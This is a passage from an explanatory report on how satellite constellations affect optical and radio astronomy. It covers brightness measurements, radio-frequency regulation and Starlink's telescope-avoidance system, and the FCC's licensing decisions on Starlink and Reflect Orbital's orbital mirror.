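The table compares every Starlink model with its competitors, using averages from Mallama and Cole. The Amazon Leo figures come from *Brightness Characterization and Modeling for Amazon Leo Satellites* (Mallama, Cole and colleagues, 2026). The third column shows how bright each satellite looks from the ground. The fourth adjusts brightness to a distance of 1,000 km, which is a fairer test of the design. The last compares the third column with the limit for the satellite's altitude.

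| Satellites | Altitude (km) | Mean magnitude | Mean adjusted to 1,000 km | Brightness as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink original | 550 | 5.05 | 5.89 | 6.0 |
| Starlink VisorSat | 550 | 6.43 | 7.21 | 1.7 |
| Starlink version 1.5 | 550 | 5.67 | 6.34 | 3.4 |
| Starlink Mini | 550 | 6.36 | 7.22 | 1.8 |
| Starlink Mini | 485 | 6.24 | 7.15 | 2.0 |
| Starlink Mini | 450 | 5.97 | 7.15 | 2.6 |
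| Starlink Direct-to-Cell | 350 | 5.16 | 6.47 | 5.4 |
| OneWeb | 1,200 | 7.85 | 7.05 | 1.0 |
| Amazon Leo | 630 | 6.44 | 6.81 | 1.9 |
| Qianfan | 955 | 5.76 | 5.24 | 5.4 |
| Guowang | 1,053 | 5.07 | 4.21 | 11 |
| AST BlueBird | 500 | 3.30 | 3.77 | 30 |

Only OneWeb's satellites meet the brightness limit on average, and by so little that about half of their measurements are still too bright. They meet it largely because they orbit higher. At 1,000 km, a SpaceX Mini would be slightly fainter than a OneWeb satellite, so SpaceX's design is at least as good, but its satellites appear brighter because they orbit lower.

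Amazon planned 3,232 Leo satellites and, unlike SpaceX in 2019, talked to astronomers early. In Space.com's *Amazon's internet-beaming satellites are bright enough to disrupt astronomical research, study finds*, the astronomer John Barentine said it was encouraging that this had "yielded some success". The success is modest, since 92 percent of 758 measurements of satellites in their normal working position were brighter than the limit, which is magnitude 7.15 at 630 km. About a quarter of the measurements were brighter than magnitude 6, bright enough to see with the naked eye under a very dark sky. Amazon intends to operate later satellites somewhat lower, where the same design would look brighter, but it is also setting up observatories to measure reflections and plans to improve the design in stages.

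AST's BlueBirds are by far the brightest, although there are few of them. They followed a prototype called BlueWalker 3, which had a 64-square-metre antenna. After talks with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds Rubin and other observatories, AST has agreed to roll and tilt its satellites to reduce the interference.

The two Chinese constellations, Guowang and Qianfan, resemble Starlink before SpaceX made any changes, or are worse. Guowang's satellites look as bright as the original Starlinks from nearly twice the height, and at equal distance they are almost five times as bright, though most were still climbing to their final orbits when they were measured. *Brightness Characteristics of the Qianfan Satellites and Evidence That Some Are Tumbling* (Mallama, Cole and colleagues, 2025) reproduces most observations of Qianfan by modelling the satellite as a matte surface facing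 the Earth. SpaceX covers this kind of surface with mirrors. Six satellites from the second launch, which had a different manufacturer, appeared to be tumbling out of control, and an operator can't darken a satellite in that state by turning its panels. Qianfan's planners want 14,000 satellites, and Mallama and colleagues expect later ones to fly near 500 and 300 km, where the same design would look one or two magnitudes brighter.

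### What the IAU CPS does with companies

The International Astronomical Union set up its centre, IAU CPS, in April 2022. NOIRLab in the United States and the SKA Observatory in Britain host it, and its more than 400 members volunteer their time. One of its four divisions, the Industry and Technology Hub, deals with companies and charges no fee. IAU CPS's *Industry & Technology Hub* lists two joint leaders, one from Amazon's satellite project and one from the SKA Observatory.

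By March 2025, representatives of 16 constellation projects and manufacturers had joined the IAU CPS's advisory group, according to its *CPS Newsletter #1* (2025). The centre also pairs companies with an astronomer, called an Astronomer Guide, who explains which features of a planned satellite would cause problems for astronomers. Di Vruno (2026), in *Astronomy-Industry collaboration*, describes this service as confidential. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to discuss a design before launch, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing which advice the company received and ignored. Di Vruno, one of the centre's associate directors, stresses that the centre "is not a regulator".

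Another division, SatHub, collects evidence. Its campaign on BlueWalker 3 brought together observers around the world and led to a published measurement of the prototype. SatHub's SatChecker tool predicts when satellites will pass over a given place, and its public database, SCORE, accepts brightness measurements from anyone, made with a research telescope or the naked eye. Because the measurements are open, a company can't choose which ones the public sees.

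The centre's advice to operators goes well beyond brightness. Eggl, Peel and colleagues, in *Mitigating Satellite Constellation Impacts on Astronomy*, ask them to:

- fly below 600 km where practicable, with as few satellites as possible;
- update predictions of each satellite's position at least every eight hours, accurate to one arcsecond across its path and one second along it;
- publish a model of how the satellite reflects light from each angle, and check it against observations from the ground;
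- choose materials and shapes that do not flare when the viewing angle changes slightly;
- raise and lower satellites quickly;
- avoid darkening a satellite in visible light by making it glow more in the infrared.

The last point applies to black paint, which turns sunlight into heat that infrared telescopes can detect. Astronomers need the position data because they can avoid a satellite only if they know where it will be. SpaceX publishes predicted positions for its satellites, including planned manoeuvres.

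Companies have cooperated to different degrees. SpaceX gave researchers laboratory measurements of its materials, and in July 2023 it told Mallama's team that it was testing turned panels on satellites still climbing to orbit, which let the team measure those satellites separately. Amazon has not published its detailed design, so Mallama's team had to use changes in brightness to work out which way its satellites were facing. Eggl and colleagues write that the centre still needs companies to come forward on their own. Meredith Rawls, who helps lead SatHub, told Scientific American that most companies had been fairly open, "but it doesn't scale". Volunteers can't approach every operator and check what each one did, and a cooperative company may still refuse a change that hurts its profits.

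### Why SpaceX made the effort

People usually offer four explanations, and the evidence supports them unequally.

Publicity probably mattered at the start. SpaceX sells internet service to households, and the 2019 photographs streaked by its satellites hurt its reputation. Its stated aim of making Starlinks invisible to the naked eye would also please the public more than it would help the Rubin Observatory. But publicity doesn't easily explain why SpaceX kept turning its satellites' solar panels at its own expense, since few customers have heard of the practice.

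Pending licences are a better-documented reason for operators to make voluntary changes. SpaceX has had applications before the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio use of US commercial satellites, for most of the years since 2020. In March 2026 it defended its plan for a million orbital data centres in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), arguing that the FCC has no jurisdiction over satellite brightness and that SpaceX's own measures were voluntary. It also reminded the FCC that the agency had counted those measures in the company's favour, and that a federal appeals court had endorsed the conclusion that they avoided significant environmental effects. The voluntary work has therefore helped SpaceX in licensing disputes, which gives it a good reason to continue. This does not prove that SpaceX did the work for that reason,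 and the first fixes came before the court's ruling.

SpaceX accepted some engineering drawbacks to make its satellites dimmer, but not measures that got in the way of the service it wanted to sell. Some of its fixes were cheap or useful to it anyway. The mirror film used commercial parts, and the company offers both film and paint to other operators at cost. Lower orbits also bring dead satellites down sooner, which SpaceX already wanted. But it also accepted hotter components and a loss of power that it called significant, and it says in *Mitigating Starlink Satellite Brightness* that it built the panel-turning into the power budget of its second generation. It dropped the visor once lasers became important, and it launched the Direct-to-Cell model although it was nearly as bright as the satellites of 2019.

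Talking with astronomers helps a company that is willing to make changes, but it does not determine how much the company will give up. SpaceX's engineers worked with Rubin's scientists from 2019, so they knew early how much brightness the camera could tolerate. This good relationship explains how SpaceX found effective fixes better than why it looked for them. Amazon also talked to astronomers from an early stage, but its satellites are still about twice as bright as the limit.

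The licensing incentive and the modest cost of the main fixes together seem the most convincing explanation. The evidence doesn't clearly show how much each mattered, because SpaceX was seeking licences, answering critics and improving its satellites at the same time.

### Is SpaceX's cooperation a model?

In December 2025 SpaceX told astronomers it agreed with the NSF that the two organisations' collaboration, which includes a 2023 coordination agreement, "should be a model moving forward". It advised other operators to "take feedback" and "be transparent", and asked whether anyone had published best practices for astronomers. SpaceX has made brightness a core design criterion for its orbital data centres, with a goal of magnitude 7.

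Astronomers give SpaceX credit for its efforts to make satellites fainter. In *Interference with optical astronomy by new bright satellites*, Rubin's chief scientist, Tyson (2026), told a National Academies meeting in June that the company "has set the standard." But Tyson added that many second-generation Starlinks are of fifth magnitude and that the third generation will be brighter still.

In its reply to SpaceX's filing, the American Astronomical Society told the FCC that most present Starlinks are brighter than the magnitude 7 limit, and called it "disingenuous" to suggest that the company could easily meet it with much larger satellites. The averages support the first point, since every Starlink model is brighter than the limit on average. For Minis at 550 km, even a measurement one standard deviation fainter than average is slightly too bright, so if the measurements follow a bell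 curve, about five in six are too bright. The Luciole survey found a lower share, 25 percent, but it counted every possible pass, including those too faint to record. The society also accused SpaceX of claiming that Starlink had already reached magnitude 7. SpaceX's wording on optical astronomy was more careful and described magnitude 7 as a target, although its phrase "successful VM7 framework" suggests the stronger claim.

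The society's other objection would apply even if SpaceX met the target. The society wrote that magnitude 7 suits a modest number of satellites and should not be read as safe for hundreds of thousands. None of SpaceX's measures reduces the number of satellites it launches.

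## Coordinating under radio law

Governments have agreed on rules for what satellites may transmit, but never on how bright they may look. Radio astronomers have had a place in those rules since 1959, which gives them the strongest formal protection of any astronomers.

A radio telescope only receives, and a satellite's signal can easily drown out the faint radio waves it collects from space. In *The Quiet Skies Report*, a primer for satellite operators, Hellbourg (2025) compares the level at which interference becomes harmful in some bands to the signal of a mobile phone tens of millions of kilometres away.

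### Who allocates the frequencies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states, maintains the Radio Regulations. This treaty divides the radio spectrum into bands and allocates each band to one or more "services", such as mobile phones, satellite links or radio astronomy. Governments revise the treaty at a conference held about every four years, with the next in 2027. National regulators apply it when they license operators.

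Astronomers can attend the meetings and submit studies, but only governments vote. The European observatories' committee on radio frequencies, CRAF, therefore spends much of its time lobbying governments, as Winkel, Garrington and colleagues (2023) explain in *Preserving your skies since 1988*. The protection astronomers win this way varies greatly from band to band.

| Status of radio astronomy | Duty of governments | Example |
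|---|---|---|
| Passive band | Allow no transmissions at all | 1,400–1,427 MHz, which contains the main hydrogen line |
| Primary | Protect telescopes from harmful interference | 1,610.6–1,613.8 MHz |
| Secondary | Give limited protection | 2,655–2,690 MHz |
| Footnote only | Take practicable steps, as each government sees fit | Around 6.65 GHz, which contains a methanol line |
| None | None | 8–10 GHz |

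The weaker grades of protection often fail. European countries gave the secondary band in the table to mobile phone networks, and in 2023 CRAF expected to lose the methanol band as well. The strong grades cover very little spectrum. *Towards Genuine Coexistence* (Indermuehle, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) lists the bands in Australia's plan, which gives radio astronomy primary status in only 210 MHz of the range from 1 to 14 GHz, less than 2 percent. Astronomers need far more, partly because the expansion of the universe shifts the signals of distant galaxies out of the protected bands. They observe outside those bands whenever the spectrum is quiet enough, but they have no right to complain about interference there.

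### How the rules define harmful interference

A radio receiver produces noise of its own, which is usually much stronger than the signal from space. Astronomers find the signal by averaging over a long time and a wide band, which evens out the noise. The fluctuation that remains is

ΔP = P / √(Δf × t)

where P is the power of the noise, Δf is the width of the band in hertz and t is the observing time in seconds. The ITU's Recommendation RA.769, which regulators treat as the standard, assumes an observation of 2,000 seconds. It counts interference as harmful if it changes ΔP by more than 10 percent.

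The band from 10.6 to 10.7 GHz is 100 million hertz wide. Over a 2,000-second observation, the square root of bandwidth times time is about 447,000, so the receiver's noise fluctuates by about 1/447,000 of its level. Interference has to stay below a tenth of that fluctuation, or about one part in 4.5 million of the receiver's noise.

RA.769 sets a threshold about 45,000 times as high for networks of widely separated telescopes that combine their signals. It allows interference of up to 1 percent of the noise because interference seldom reaches distant telescopes in the same form.

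With many satellites overhead, regulators need the sum of their contributions. They use a quantity called equivalent power flux density:

EPFD = Σ (Pᵢ × Gᵢ) / (4π × dᵢ²) × (Rᵢ / Rmax)

For each satellite i, Pᵢ is the transmitted power, Gᵢ is how strongly the satellite's antenna concentrates that power towards the telescope, and dᵢ is the distance to the telescope. The last factor is the telescope's sensitivity in the satellite's direction, as a fraction of its sensitivity where the telescope is pointing. This fraction is tiny for most satellites but never zero, because every dish picks up a little radiation from all sides through its "sidelobes".

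Another recommendation, RA.1513, sets the limits on spoiled data at 2 percent for one constellation and 5 percent for all together. In a ten-hour observation, that allows 12 minutes for one constellation and 30 for all. Indermuehle and colleagues see no prospect of a procedure for dividing the 5 percent, even between geostationary satellites and those in lower orbits. Operators usually show compliance by simulation, and Hellbourg warns that the antenna patterns in such studies may understate real sidelobes.

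### The band next to Starlink's downlink

Starlink satellites send internet data to the ground at 10.7 to 12.7 GHz. Radio astronomy has primary status in the band immediately below, from 10.6 to 10.7 GHz, and the treaty bans all transmissions in the top fifth of that band. Filters cut off gradually and amplifiers distort the signal, so some of a transmitter's power spills into neighbouring frequencies.

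In 2019 the NSF and SpaceX finalised an agreement to keep Starlink within the international protection standards for the 10.6–10.7 GHz band. The agreement fulfilled a condition of SpaceX's FCC licence. Radio astronomers had a legal claim to the band, a threshold to measure against, and a regulator whose licence SpaceX needed, none of which optical astronomers had in 2019.

The agreement seems to have worked for the band it covers, although much of the evidence comes from calculations. Winkel and colleagues write that Starlink and OneWeb meet the protection criteria "on paper", but they also studied a danger that the criteria don't cover. Modern receivers take in a very wide range of frequencies, so strong signals in a satellite operator's own band can overload them and spoil the protected band as well. Germany, Spain and Italy responded by requiring Starlink not to aim its beams at the areas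 around their radio telescopes.

### GLONASS and Iridium at 1612 MHz

Hydroxyl molecules around ageing stars emit radio waves at 1,612.235 MHz. This frequency is a physical property of the molecule, so astronomers can't switch to another one to study the emission. The ITU gave radio astronomy primary status from 1,610.6 to 1,613.8 MHz in 1992, but two satellite systems still caused interference in the band.

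In the 1990s and early 2000s, signals from GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, leaked into a radio astronomy band and disturbed observatories around the world. According to Hellbourg, fixing this took a coordinated international effort by the operators and astronomers. Winkel and colleagues count the extra measures against GLONASS interference among the successes of the Committee on Radio Astronomy Frequencies (CRAF).

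Interference from Iridium, a satellite phone network, has been much harder to eliminate. Iridium transmits between 1,618 and 1,626 MHz, several megahertz above the protected band, but its signals mix with one another inside the satellites. Two signals at 1,619 and 1,625 MHz, for example, can produce a third at 2 × 1,619 − 1,625 = 1,613 MHz, inside the protected band. This mixing produces regularly spaced unwanted signals about as strong as those from many of the brighter stars that astronomers look for there. *Iridium Satellite Signals* (2019) reports that no simulation available before launch showed any sign of this interference.

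In 1998 Iridium signed an agreement with CRAF to protect the band fully from 1 January 2006. After that date, several European observatories and Germany's satellite monitoring station at Leeheim still measured interference above the RA.769 threshold. European regulators then decided to authorise satellite phones only if the network's transmissions were compatible with radio astronomy, and Germany's regulator threatened to revoke Iridium's licence.

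Iridium promised that its next generation of satellites would solve the problem, and its simulations predicted data loss below 2 percent. The first launched in 2017. Leeheim's measurements showed less interference than before, but still too much. A report by European regulators in 2023, seventeen years after the deadline, found that the excess had shrunk steadily but not disappeared. Iridium said that further software changes would bring it within the limits. The company kept operating throughout, which CRAF considers a clear violation of the Radio Regulations.

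Astronomers had almost everything they could want in this dispute, including primary status, a numerical threshold, a signed agreement with a date, and official measurements, but no government was willing to switch the service off. The ITU relies on governments to coordinate with each other and has no direct means of enforcement. A German licence covers only Germany, while the satellites leak signals over the whole world, so revoking it would have cut off German customers without stopping the leakage elsewhere.

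Timing probably mattered too. Astronomers discovered the fault in Iridium's satellites after launch, and operators can't refit satellites in orbit. SpaceX, by contrast, agreed to its terms in the year it began launching Starlink. The Iridium agreement still had some use, because it gave regulators a threshold to measure interference against for a quarter of a century, and the interference fell.

### How live coordination works

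The 2019 agreement protects 100 MHz. Starlink's downlink is twenty times as wide, and astronomers want to observe in that band too. The simplest way to help is to keep beams away from telescopes. SpaceX leaves gaps in its coverage, on the order of 10 km, around American observatories. But joint tests showed that a satellite serving customers far away can still send a strong signal into a telescope if it passes through the part of the sky where the telescope is pointing. In the worst case, the signal can destroy the receiver's first amplifier.

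SpaceX and the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) therefore built a system in which telescopes report where they are looking. Nhan, De Pree and colleagues (2025), in *ODS*, a paper by staff of both organisations, describe the steps:

1. Software at the observatory reads the telescope's schedule. Usually within half an hour of an observation's start, it enters the telescope's location, direction, frequencies and observing time in a secure database.
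2. Starlink's network queries the database and passes the information to the satellites.
3. A satellite that stays outside an agreed outer angle from the telescope's line of sight carries on as normal.
4. A satellite that comes inside the outer angle points its beams far from the telescope, typically 180 km away.
5. A satellite that comes inside a smaller, inner angle briefly stops transmitting in the band.
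6. SpaceX later sends the observatory logs of which satellites reacted and when, so that astronomers can check them against their data.

Astronomers who use the telescope do nothing differently. They can ask to keep an observation out of the database, but then the satellites won't avoid it.

The angles depend on the telescope and the frequency. A dish's field of view widens with wavelength. It is nearly six times as wide at the frequencies of Starlink's direct-to-phone service (1,990–1,995 MHz) as at the internet frequencies. The phone signal also has to be stronger. A satellite crosses a large dish's view in a few seconds at internet frequencies, but the phone service can disturb a telescope for several minutes.

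### Tests at Green Bank and the Very Large Array

From autumn 2023, NRAO and SpaceX ran two experiments with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia, keeping it pointed at a fixed position in the sky that many Starlinks would pass close to. Nhan and colleagues compare two of the passes, with the inner angle set at 0.5 degrees. One satellite came within 0.17 degrees of the line of sight and switched off its transmission, and the telescope recorded a nearly normal spectrum. Another passed at 0.54 degrees, just outside the limit, and kept transmitting, and the telescope recorded much more interference. Two passes are a small sample, but a preliminary analysis of both experiments also found that the method greatly reduced the interference.

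At the Very Large Array (VLA), a group of dishes in New Mexico, the teams first tested whether Starlink could serve nearby customers. They placed user terminals on the Alamo Navajo Reservation, about 40 km away, while the satellites avoided illuminating the array. Nhan's slides report about 36 such tests.

The live system then ran during ordinary science observations, and Nhan and colleagues examined the first six weeks of 2025. On days when the array observed longer in Starlink's bands, proportionally more satellites took avoiding action, and only a minority of those had to switch off. In one randomly chosen observation from that January, the times in SpaceX's log matched the times when public orbit data put the satellite near the line of sight. This is good evidence, not resting on SpaceX's word alone, that the satellites respond. It is weaker evidence of how much science the system has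 saved, because measuring that would require comparing finished results with and without it.

### How far the system has spread

NRAO lists the system as active at the VLA since August 2024 for Starlink's internet band and since January 2025 for its phone band. The Very Long Baseline Array, ten dishes spread across the United States, has used it for both bands since September 2025. Green Bank, where tests first showed that the method worked, was still testing the system for the internet band in 2026 and developing it for the phone band.

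Satellites also avoid the telescopes of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, the MIT Haystack Observatory and the Hat Creek observatory in California. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026), which describes a search for signals from alien technology, reports that a ten-hour observation at Hat Creek triggers about 50 avoidances by Starlink's phone service, or one every 12 minutes.

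NRAO's *ODS Adoption* lists Starlink as the only constellation that avoids telescopes this way in regular operation. Amazon is still planning its version, and AST SpaceMobile is testing. In *NRAO Spectrum Management Update*, De Pree (2026) lists foreign-owned constellations and the funding needed to expand the system among the observatory's challenges.

No international rule requires an operator to take part. FCC licences require operators in the United States to coordinate with radio observatories, but Nhan and colleagues note that some have done so only on a best-efforts basis. SpaceX committed to coordinate dynamically in its second agreement with the NSF, which the NSF dates to 2022 and the American Astronomical Society to 2023. An observatory outside the United States has to approach each company itself.

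The method also has a technical gap, because it deals with satellites one at a time and does not add up their combined interference. Indermuehle and colleagues calculate that a fleet of 300,000 satellites would have about 10,000 above the horizon at any moment, but an average of only 0.2 in the main view of a 12-metre dish. Nearly all the lasting interference would come through the dish's sidelobes, from satellites the system does not act on.

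In *SkyShare*, Mehri, Ron and colleagues (2026) propose planning the whole constellation's beams together. Their scheduler predicts where the satellites will be, calculates the total interference at each telescope, and assigns customers to the satellites whose positions cause the least. In simulations with real Starlink orbits and 25 telescope sites, it kept interference within the limits and left up to 91 percent fewer areas without service than the present method. The simulation simplifies details that a real network would have to handle, but the result suggests that operators could protect telescopes better without losing more customers.

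### Radiation from satellite electronics

All of these arrangements concern signals that satellites transmit intentionally, or the spillover from them. Satellites also radiate unintentionally from their power converters, computers and clocks, which give off radio waves as all electronics do, and switching off a beam does not stop these emissions.

Di Vruno, Winkel and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended electromagnetic radiation from Starlink satellites detected with LOFAR*, used LOFAR, a low-frequency radio telescope centred in the Netherlands, to observe 68 satellites between 110 and 188 MHz, far below the frequencies that Starlink uses for its service. They detected radiation from 47 of them. Radiation spread over a wide range of frequencies reached 0.1 to 10 janskys, the unit astronomers use for the strength of radio sources, and narrow spikes reached 10 to 500 janskys. Iridium's unwanted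 comb is about 1 jansky at most observatories, though at a different frequency.

Second-generation Starlink satellites emit unintended radiation about ten times as strong as the first generation's, according to Indermuehle and colleagues. *Bright unintended electromagnetic radiation from second-generation Starlink satellites* (2024) describes the follow-up observations, made with LOFAR. In *Detection of intended and unintended emissions from Starlink satellites*, Grigg (2023) used a prototype station in Western Australia, at the site of SKA-Low, a giant low-frequency telescope now under construction. The station detected both intended and unintended signals from Starlink satellites, some as strong as a million janskys.

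The largest survey so far extended to higher frequencies. In *SNIFFLES I*, Indermuehle and Lourenço (2026) used the 22-metre Mopra telescope in Australia to track individual satellites from four constellations, making 4,629 observations that took 376 hours. A satellite's motion shifts the frequency of its signal predictably, which let the researchers identify the source and helped them separate accidental radiation from multiples of an intended transmission. A signal at twice the transmitted frequency shifts by twice as much, while radiation from unrelated electronics shifts by the ordinary amount.

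They made 2,345 detections, intended and unintended, at more than 300 frequencies. Some fell in protected bands, including one at 1,613.19 MHz, in the same hydroxyl band that Iridium interfered with. At 2,700 MHz, one version of Starlink emitted unintended radiation in 77 percent of observations. They detected nothing from the 125 Amazon satellites they observed, so a quieter design may be possible.

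Indermuehle and colleagues used these measurements to model the combined effect of about 12,000 satellites. They conclude that satellites already exceed the threshold for single telescopes in two primary bands, near 2.7 and 5 GHz. For a future fleet of 300,000 to stay within that threshold, every satellite feature they could calibrate would have to be at least 100 times weaker. The projection assumes that future satellites will resemble today's, though better engineering could change that.

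### Where the law stops

The Radio Regulations distinguish "radiation", meaning radio waves from any source, from "emission", meaning radiation from a transmitting station. Most of the treaty's precise rules concern emissions. Noise from a power converter is not part of a transmission, so it has no assigned band.

Indermuehle and Lourenço argue that the treaty covers it anyway. One article requires governments to take all practicable steps to prevent electrical apparatus "of any kind" from causing harmful interference, and the preamble applies to all stations, whatever their purpose. They concede that this is only one of several legitimate readings. Even on their reading, regulators would still lack an agreed definition, a way to measure satellites in orbit, numerical limits and a means of enforcement.

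National rules have a similar gap. Electronic equipment on the ground must meet interference standards, but spacecraft have no mandatory standard. Manufacturers follow their own standards, which keep a satellite's parts from interfering with one another but are far too loose to protect a telescope.

Regulators have responded slowly. The 2027 ITU conference will consider unwanted emissions from low-orbiting satellite constellations into radio astronomy's primary bands. This could tighten the rules on spillover from transmissions, but it may not cover accidental radiation, which the treaty's definition of unwanted emissions doesn't clearly include. In August 2026 ITU members were still discussing what to call accidental radiation. Satellite navigation depends on measurements of the Earth's rotation made with radio telescopes. The scientists who make these measurements want protection across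 a wider range of frequencies and are trying to get this on the agenda of the 2031 conference.

In the United States, the American Astronomical Society raised the problem of accidental radiation in January 2026, when SpaceX sought permission for 15,000 satellites at about 320 to 340 km. It pointed out that astronomers had already measured such radiation above the RA.769 levels from satellites at 500 to 600 km, and that radiation from lower satellites would be stronger on the ground. By the inverse-square law, the same satellite overhead delivers about 2.8 times as much power from 330 km as from 550 km. The society proposed no numerical limit but asked the FCC to keep encouraging SpaceX and the NSF to work on the problem together.

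The FCC's proposed overhaul of its licensing rules would keep the duty to coordinate with the NSF. In its comments on the proposal, the American Astronomical Society welcomed new coordination requirements for some satellite services between 137 and 150 MHz, where LOFAR detected the radiation. Those requirements apply to operators that transmit in these bands, so they would not by themselves oblige an internet constellation to reduce the radiation from its electronics.

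For now, reducing these emissions depends mainly on voluntary measures by satellite operators. After astronomers told SpaceX about the problem, the company began measuring its satellites' radio emissions in radio-proof chambers before launch. The tests can't reproduce the temperatures of space or fully unfolded solar panels, and Indermuehle and Lourenço found radiation from satellites in orbit that the tests had missed. According to Telecompaper's *Satellite interference threatens radio astronomy and GPS accuracy*, the Australian radio astronomer Steven Tingay was still warning in November 2026 that existing rules do not deal adequately with these emissions.

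## Using licences to protect optical astronomy

Satellite operators control their satellites by radio, so a US commercial operator needs an FCC licence even if its satellites affect astronomers only by reflecting light. This licensing requirement gave optical astronomers some leverage over operators, which the FCC used on their behalf in 2022 but refused to use in 2026.

### The 2022 condition on Starlink

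In 2020 SpaceX applied to launch nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites. The FCC approved the first 7,500 in December 2022, on condition that SpaceX work with the NSF towards a mutually acceptable agreement on protecting optical astronomy. SpaceX also had to report each year on whether it had reached an agreement and what it had done to make its satellites fainter. The NSF announced an agreement on 10 January 2023, less than six weeks after the approval.

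According to the NSF's announcement, SpaceX promised to keep working to dim its satellites to magnitude 7 or fainter, by changing their design, turning them in orbit or other means. It also promised to keep them at about 700 km or lower and to publish their orbits so that astronomers could plan around them. Observatories had to switch off their lasers when certain satellites passed overhead, but SpaceX dropped this requirement for Starlinks after an analysis found little risk to them. Large telescopes use these lasers to make artificial stars in the upper atmosphere, which help them correct for the blurring caused by the air.

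The promises on altitude and lasers are easy to check. Anyone can look up a satellite's height, and an observatory knows whether it still has to shut off its laser. The promise on brightness is much weaker because a company can "work towards" magnitude 7 indefinitely. The agreement set no deadline and did not specify what share of satellites had to comply, and the FCC had required SpaceX only to negotiate and report. SpaceX could therefore launch its much brighter Direct-to-Cell model without clearly breaking its promise.

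On 9 January 2026 the FCC authorised another 7,500 satellites, bringing the total to 15,000. It deferred a decision on the remaining 14,988, which SatNews (2026) describes as intended for orbits above 600 km. The deferral suited astronomers because higher satellites stay sunlit for longer, though that may not have been the FCC's reason.

The January order kept the practice of approving SpaceX's plans in instalments. This probably matters as much as the wording of any condition, because astronomers can object to the next instalment.

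### Reflect Orbital's mirror

On 9 July 2026 the head of the FCC's Space Bureau approved Eärendil-1, a test satellite from Reflect Orbital, which wants to sell sunlight at night. *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* (Randolph, 2026) describes its steerable mirror, which is 18 metres wide and would look up to four times brighter than a full moon to anyone in its beam. The licence lasts two years instead of the usual 15.

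More than 1,800 people wrote to the FCC about the application, roughly two thirds of them apparently using templates from campaign groups. Only the American Astronomical Society filed a valid petition to deny the application. The Argentine and Spanish astronomical societies tried to, but left out the required affidavits and proof that they had sent copies to the other parties, so the FCC treated their filings as informal objections.

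The International Astronomical Union asked for five conditions:

- data on how the mirror scatters light, with estimates of its effect on the night sky at different distances from the beam;
- a workable plan for controlling the beam in every phase of the mission;
- no pointing within 160 km of a listed observatory;
- a public schedule of where the mirror will point, to protect amateur astronomers' eyes;
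- continued consultation with the NSF and the American Astronomical Society.

The 160 km distance comes from geometry. Air scatters light much more strongly below an altitude of about 30 km, so the beam would appear as a glowing column of roughly that height. From 160 km away, allowing for the curve of the Earth, the top of the column is about 10 degrees above the horizon, lower than most telescopes look.

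The FCC refused all five conditions. In its *Order and Authorization* (2026), the FCC's Space Bureau called them redundant because Reflect Orbital had already promised to coordinate with astronomers. The American Astronomical Society replied that, despite the talks, it still needed to know how bright the mirror would be while turning, where the company would test it and how the company would choose the areas to avoid. The FCC answered that imposing conditions now would prejudge the talks.

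Reflect Orbital's licence requires it to keep the commitments it made to the FCC, including one to coordinate with NASA and the NSF to protect optical astronomy. If it refused to meet with the agencies at all, it would presumably breach its licence. But it does not have to reach an agreement with anyone, whereas SpaceX was supposed to in 2022. Zhang (2026), in *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers*, reports that this omission dismayed the American Astronomical Society.

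### Does the FCC have power over reflected light?

The Space Bureau mainly argued that Congress never gave the FCC authority over reflected light. The Communications Act of 1934 forbids anyone to transmit by radio without a licence, and requires the FCC to grant one when doing so serves the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Astronomers would like "interest" to include the interests of science. The FCC replied that the phrase doesn't create new powers, and that licensing a spacecraft's radio doesn't give it control over everything else the spacecraft does.

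The Bureau cited a 2005 case in which an appeals court took the same view. The FCC had tried to make digital televisions obey a "broadcast flag", a signal meant to limit copying, and the court ruled that its authority over the reception of signals did not extend to the internal design of the set. A satellite's mirror is a fairly close comparison. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If the FCC had refused the licence because of the light its satellite would reflect, Reflect Orbital would have had a good chance of winning in court.

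Some members of Congress also want the FCC to regulate only radio. Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee wrote to the FCC about its planned overhaul of satellite licensing, warning that tying spectrum licences to broader operational requirements could exceed its authority. They were objecting to rules on space safety, which has a much closer connection to radio than astronomy does. According to Akin, the FCC adopted the overhaul anyway on 22 July, by three votes to none.

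The FCC's position is less clear-cut than this suggests, because it already regulates space debris. It justified its first debris rules in 2004 by arguing that debris raises the cost of satellite service and makes it less reliable, and so affects the use of radio. Reflected light doesn't interfere with anyone's radio link, so the FCC can treat it differently from debris. But the debris rules show that the FCC's authority can extend beyond transmissions when it finds a connection to them.

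The Bureau also counted benefits more broadly than harms. It found the licence to be in the public interest partly because the mirror test would promote American innovation and leadership in space, which are not radio matters either, but it ruled that the harms from the same mirror were outside its review. The FCC's best defence is another part of the Act, which makes it national policy to encourage new technologies and puts the burden of proof on those who oppose them. If that defence holds, the imbalance comes from the Act, and only Congress can correct it.

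The FCC's view is hardest to reconcile with the optical condition it attached to SpaceX's Starlink licence in 2022. The order on Eärendil-1 cites that licence only when discussing environmental review, and the Bureau did not explain how the condition had been lawful. It may have been lawful because it only required SpaceX to negotiate and report. It may also have survived because nobody with an interest in removing it challenged it in court. SpaceX had accepted the condition, and the dark-sky group that sued over the licence wanted stricter environmental review. In 2024 the judges upheld the licence without having to decide whether the FCC could regulate brightness.

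The Bureau also argued that, even if it did have authority over the mirror, one satellite on a short mission was unlikely to do the harm that objectors described. One of these harms was eye injury. Reflect Orbital had calculated that a person could be injured only by looking straight at the satellite through a telescope more than 12 inches wide, and the Bureau judged this risk to be small and outweighed by the benefits of the test. The American Astronomical Society answered that many amateurs and students use telescopes of that size, and that the calculation had not been peer reviewed.

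The second argument covers only a single satellite. The Bureau dismissed objections to the 50,000 mirrors planned for 2035 as hypothetical, and said that approving one did not commit it to approving more. The first argument has no such limit, because if reflected light is outside the FCC's authority for one mirror, it is also outside for 50,000, as the American Astronomical Society pointed out. Five groups, including Earthjustice and DarkSky International, used PEER's *Petition* (2026) on 6 August to ask the FCC to review and reverse the approval.

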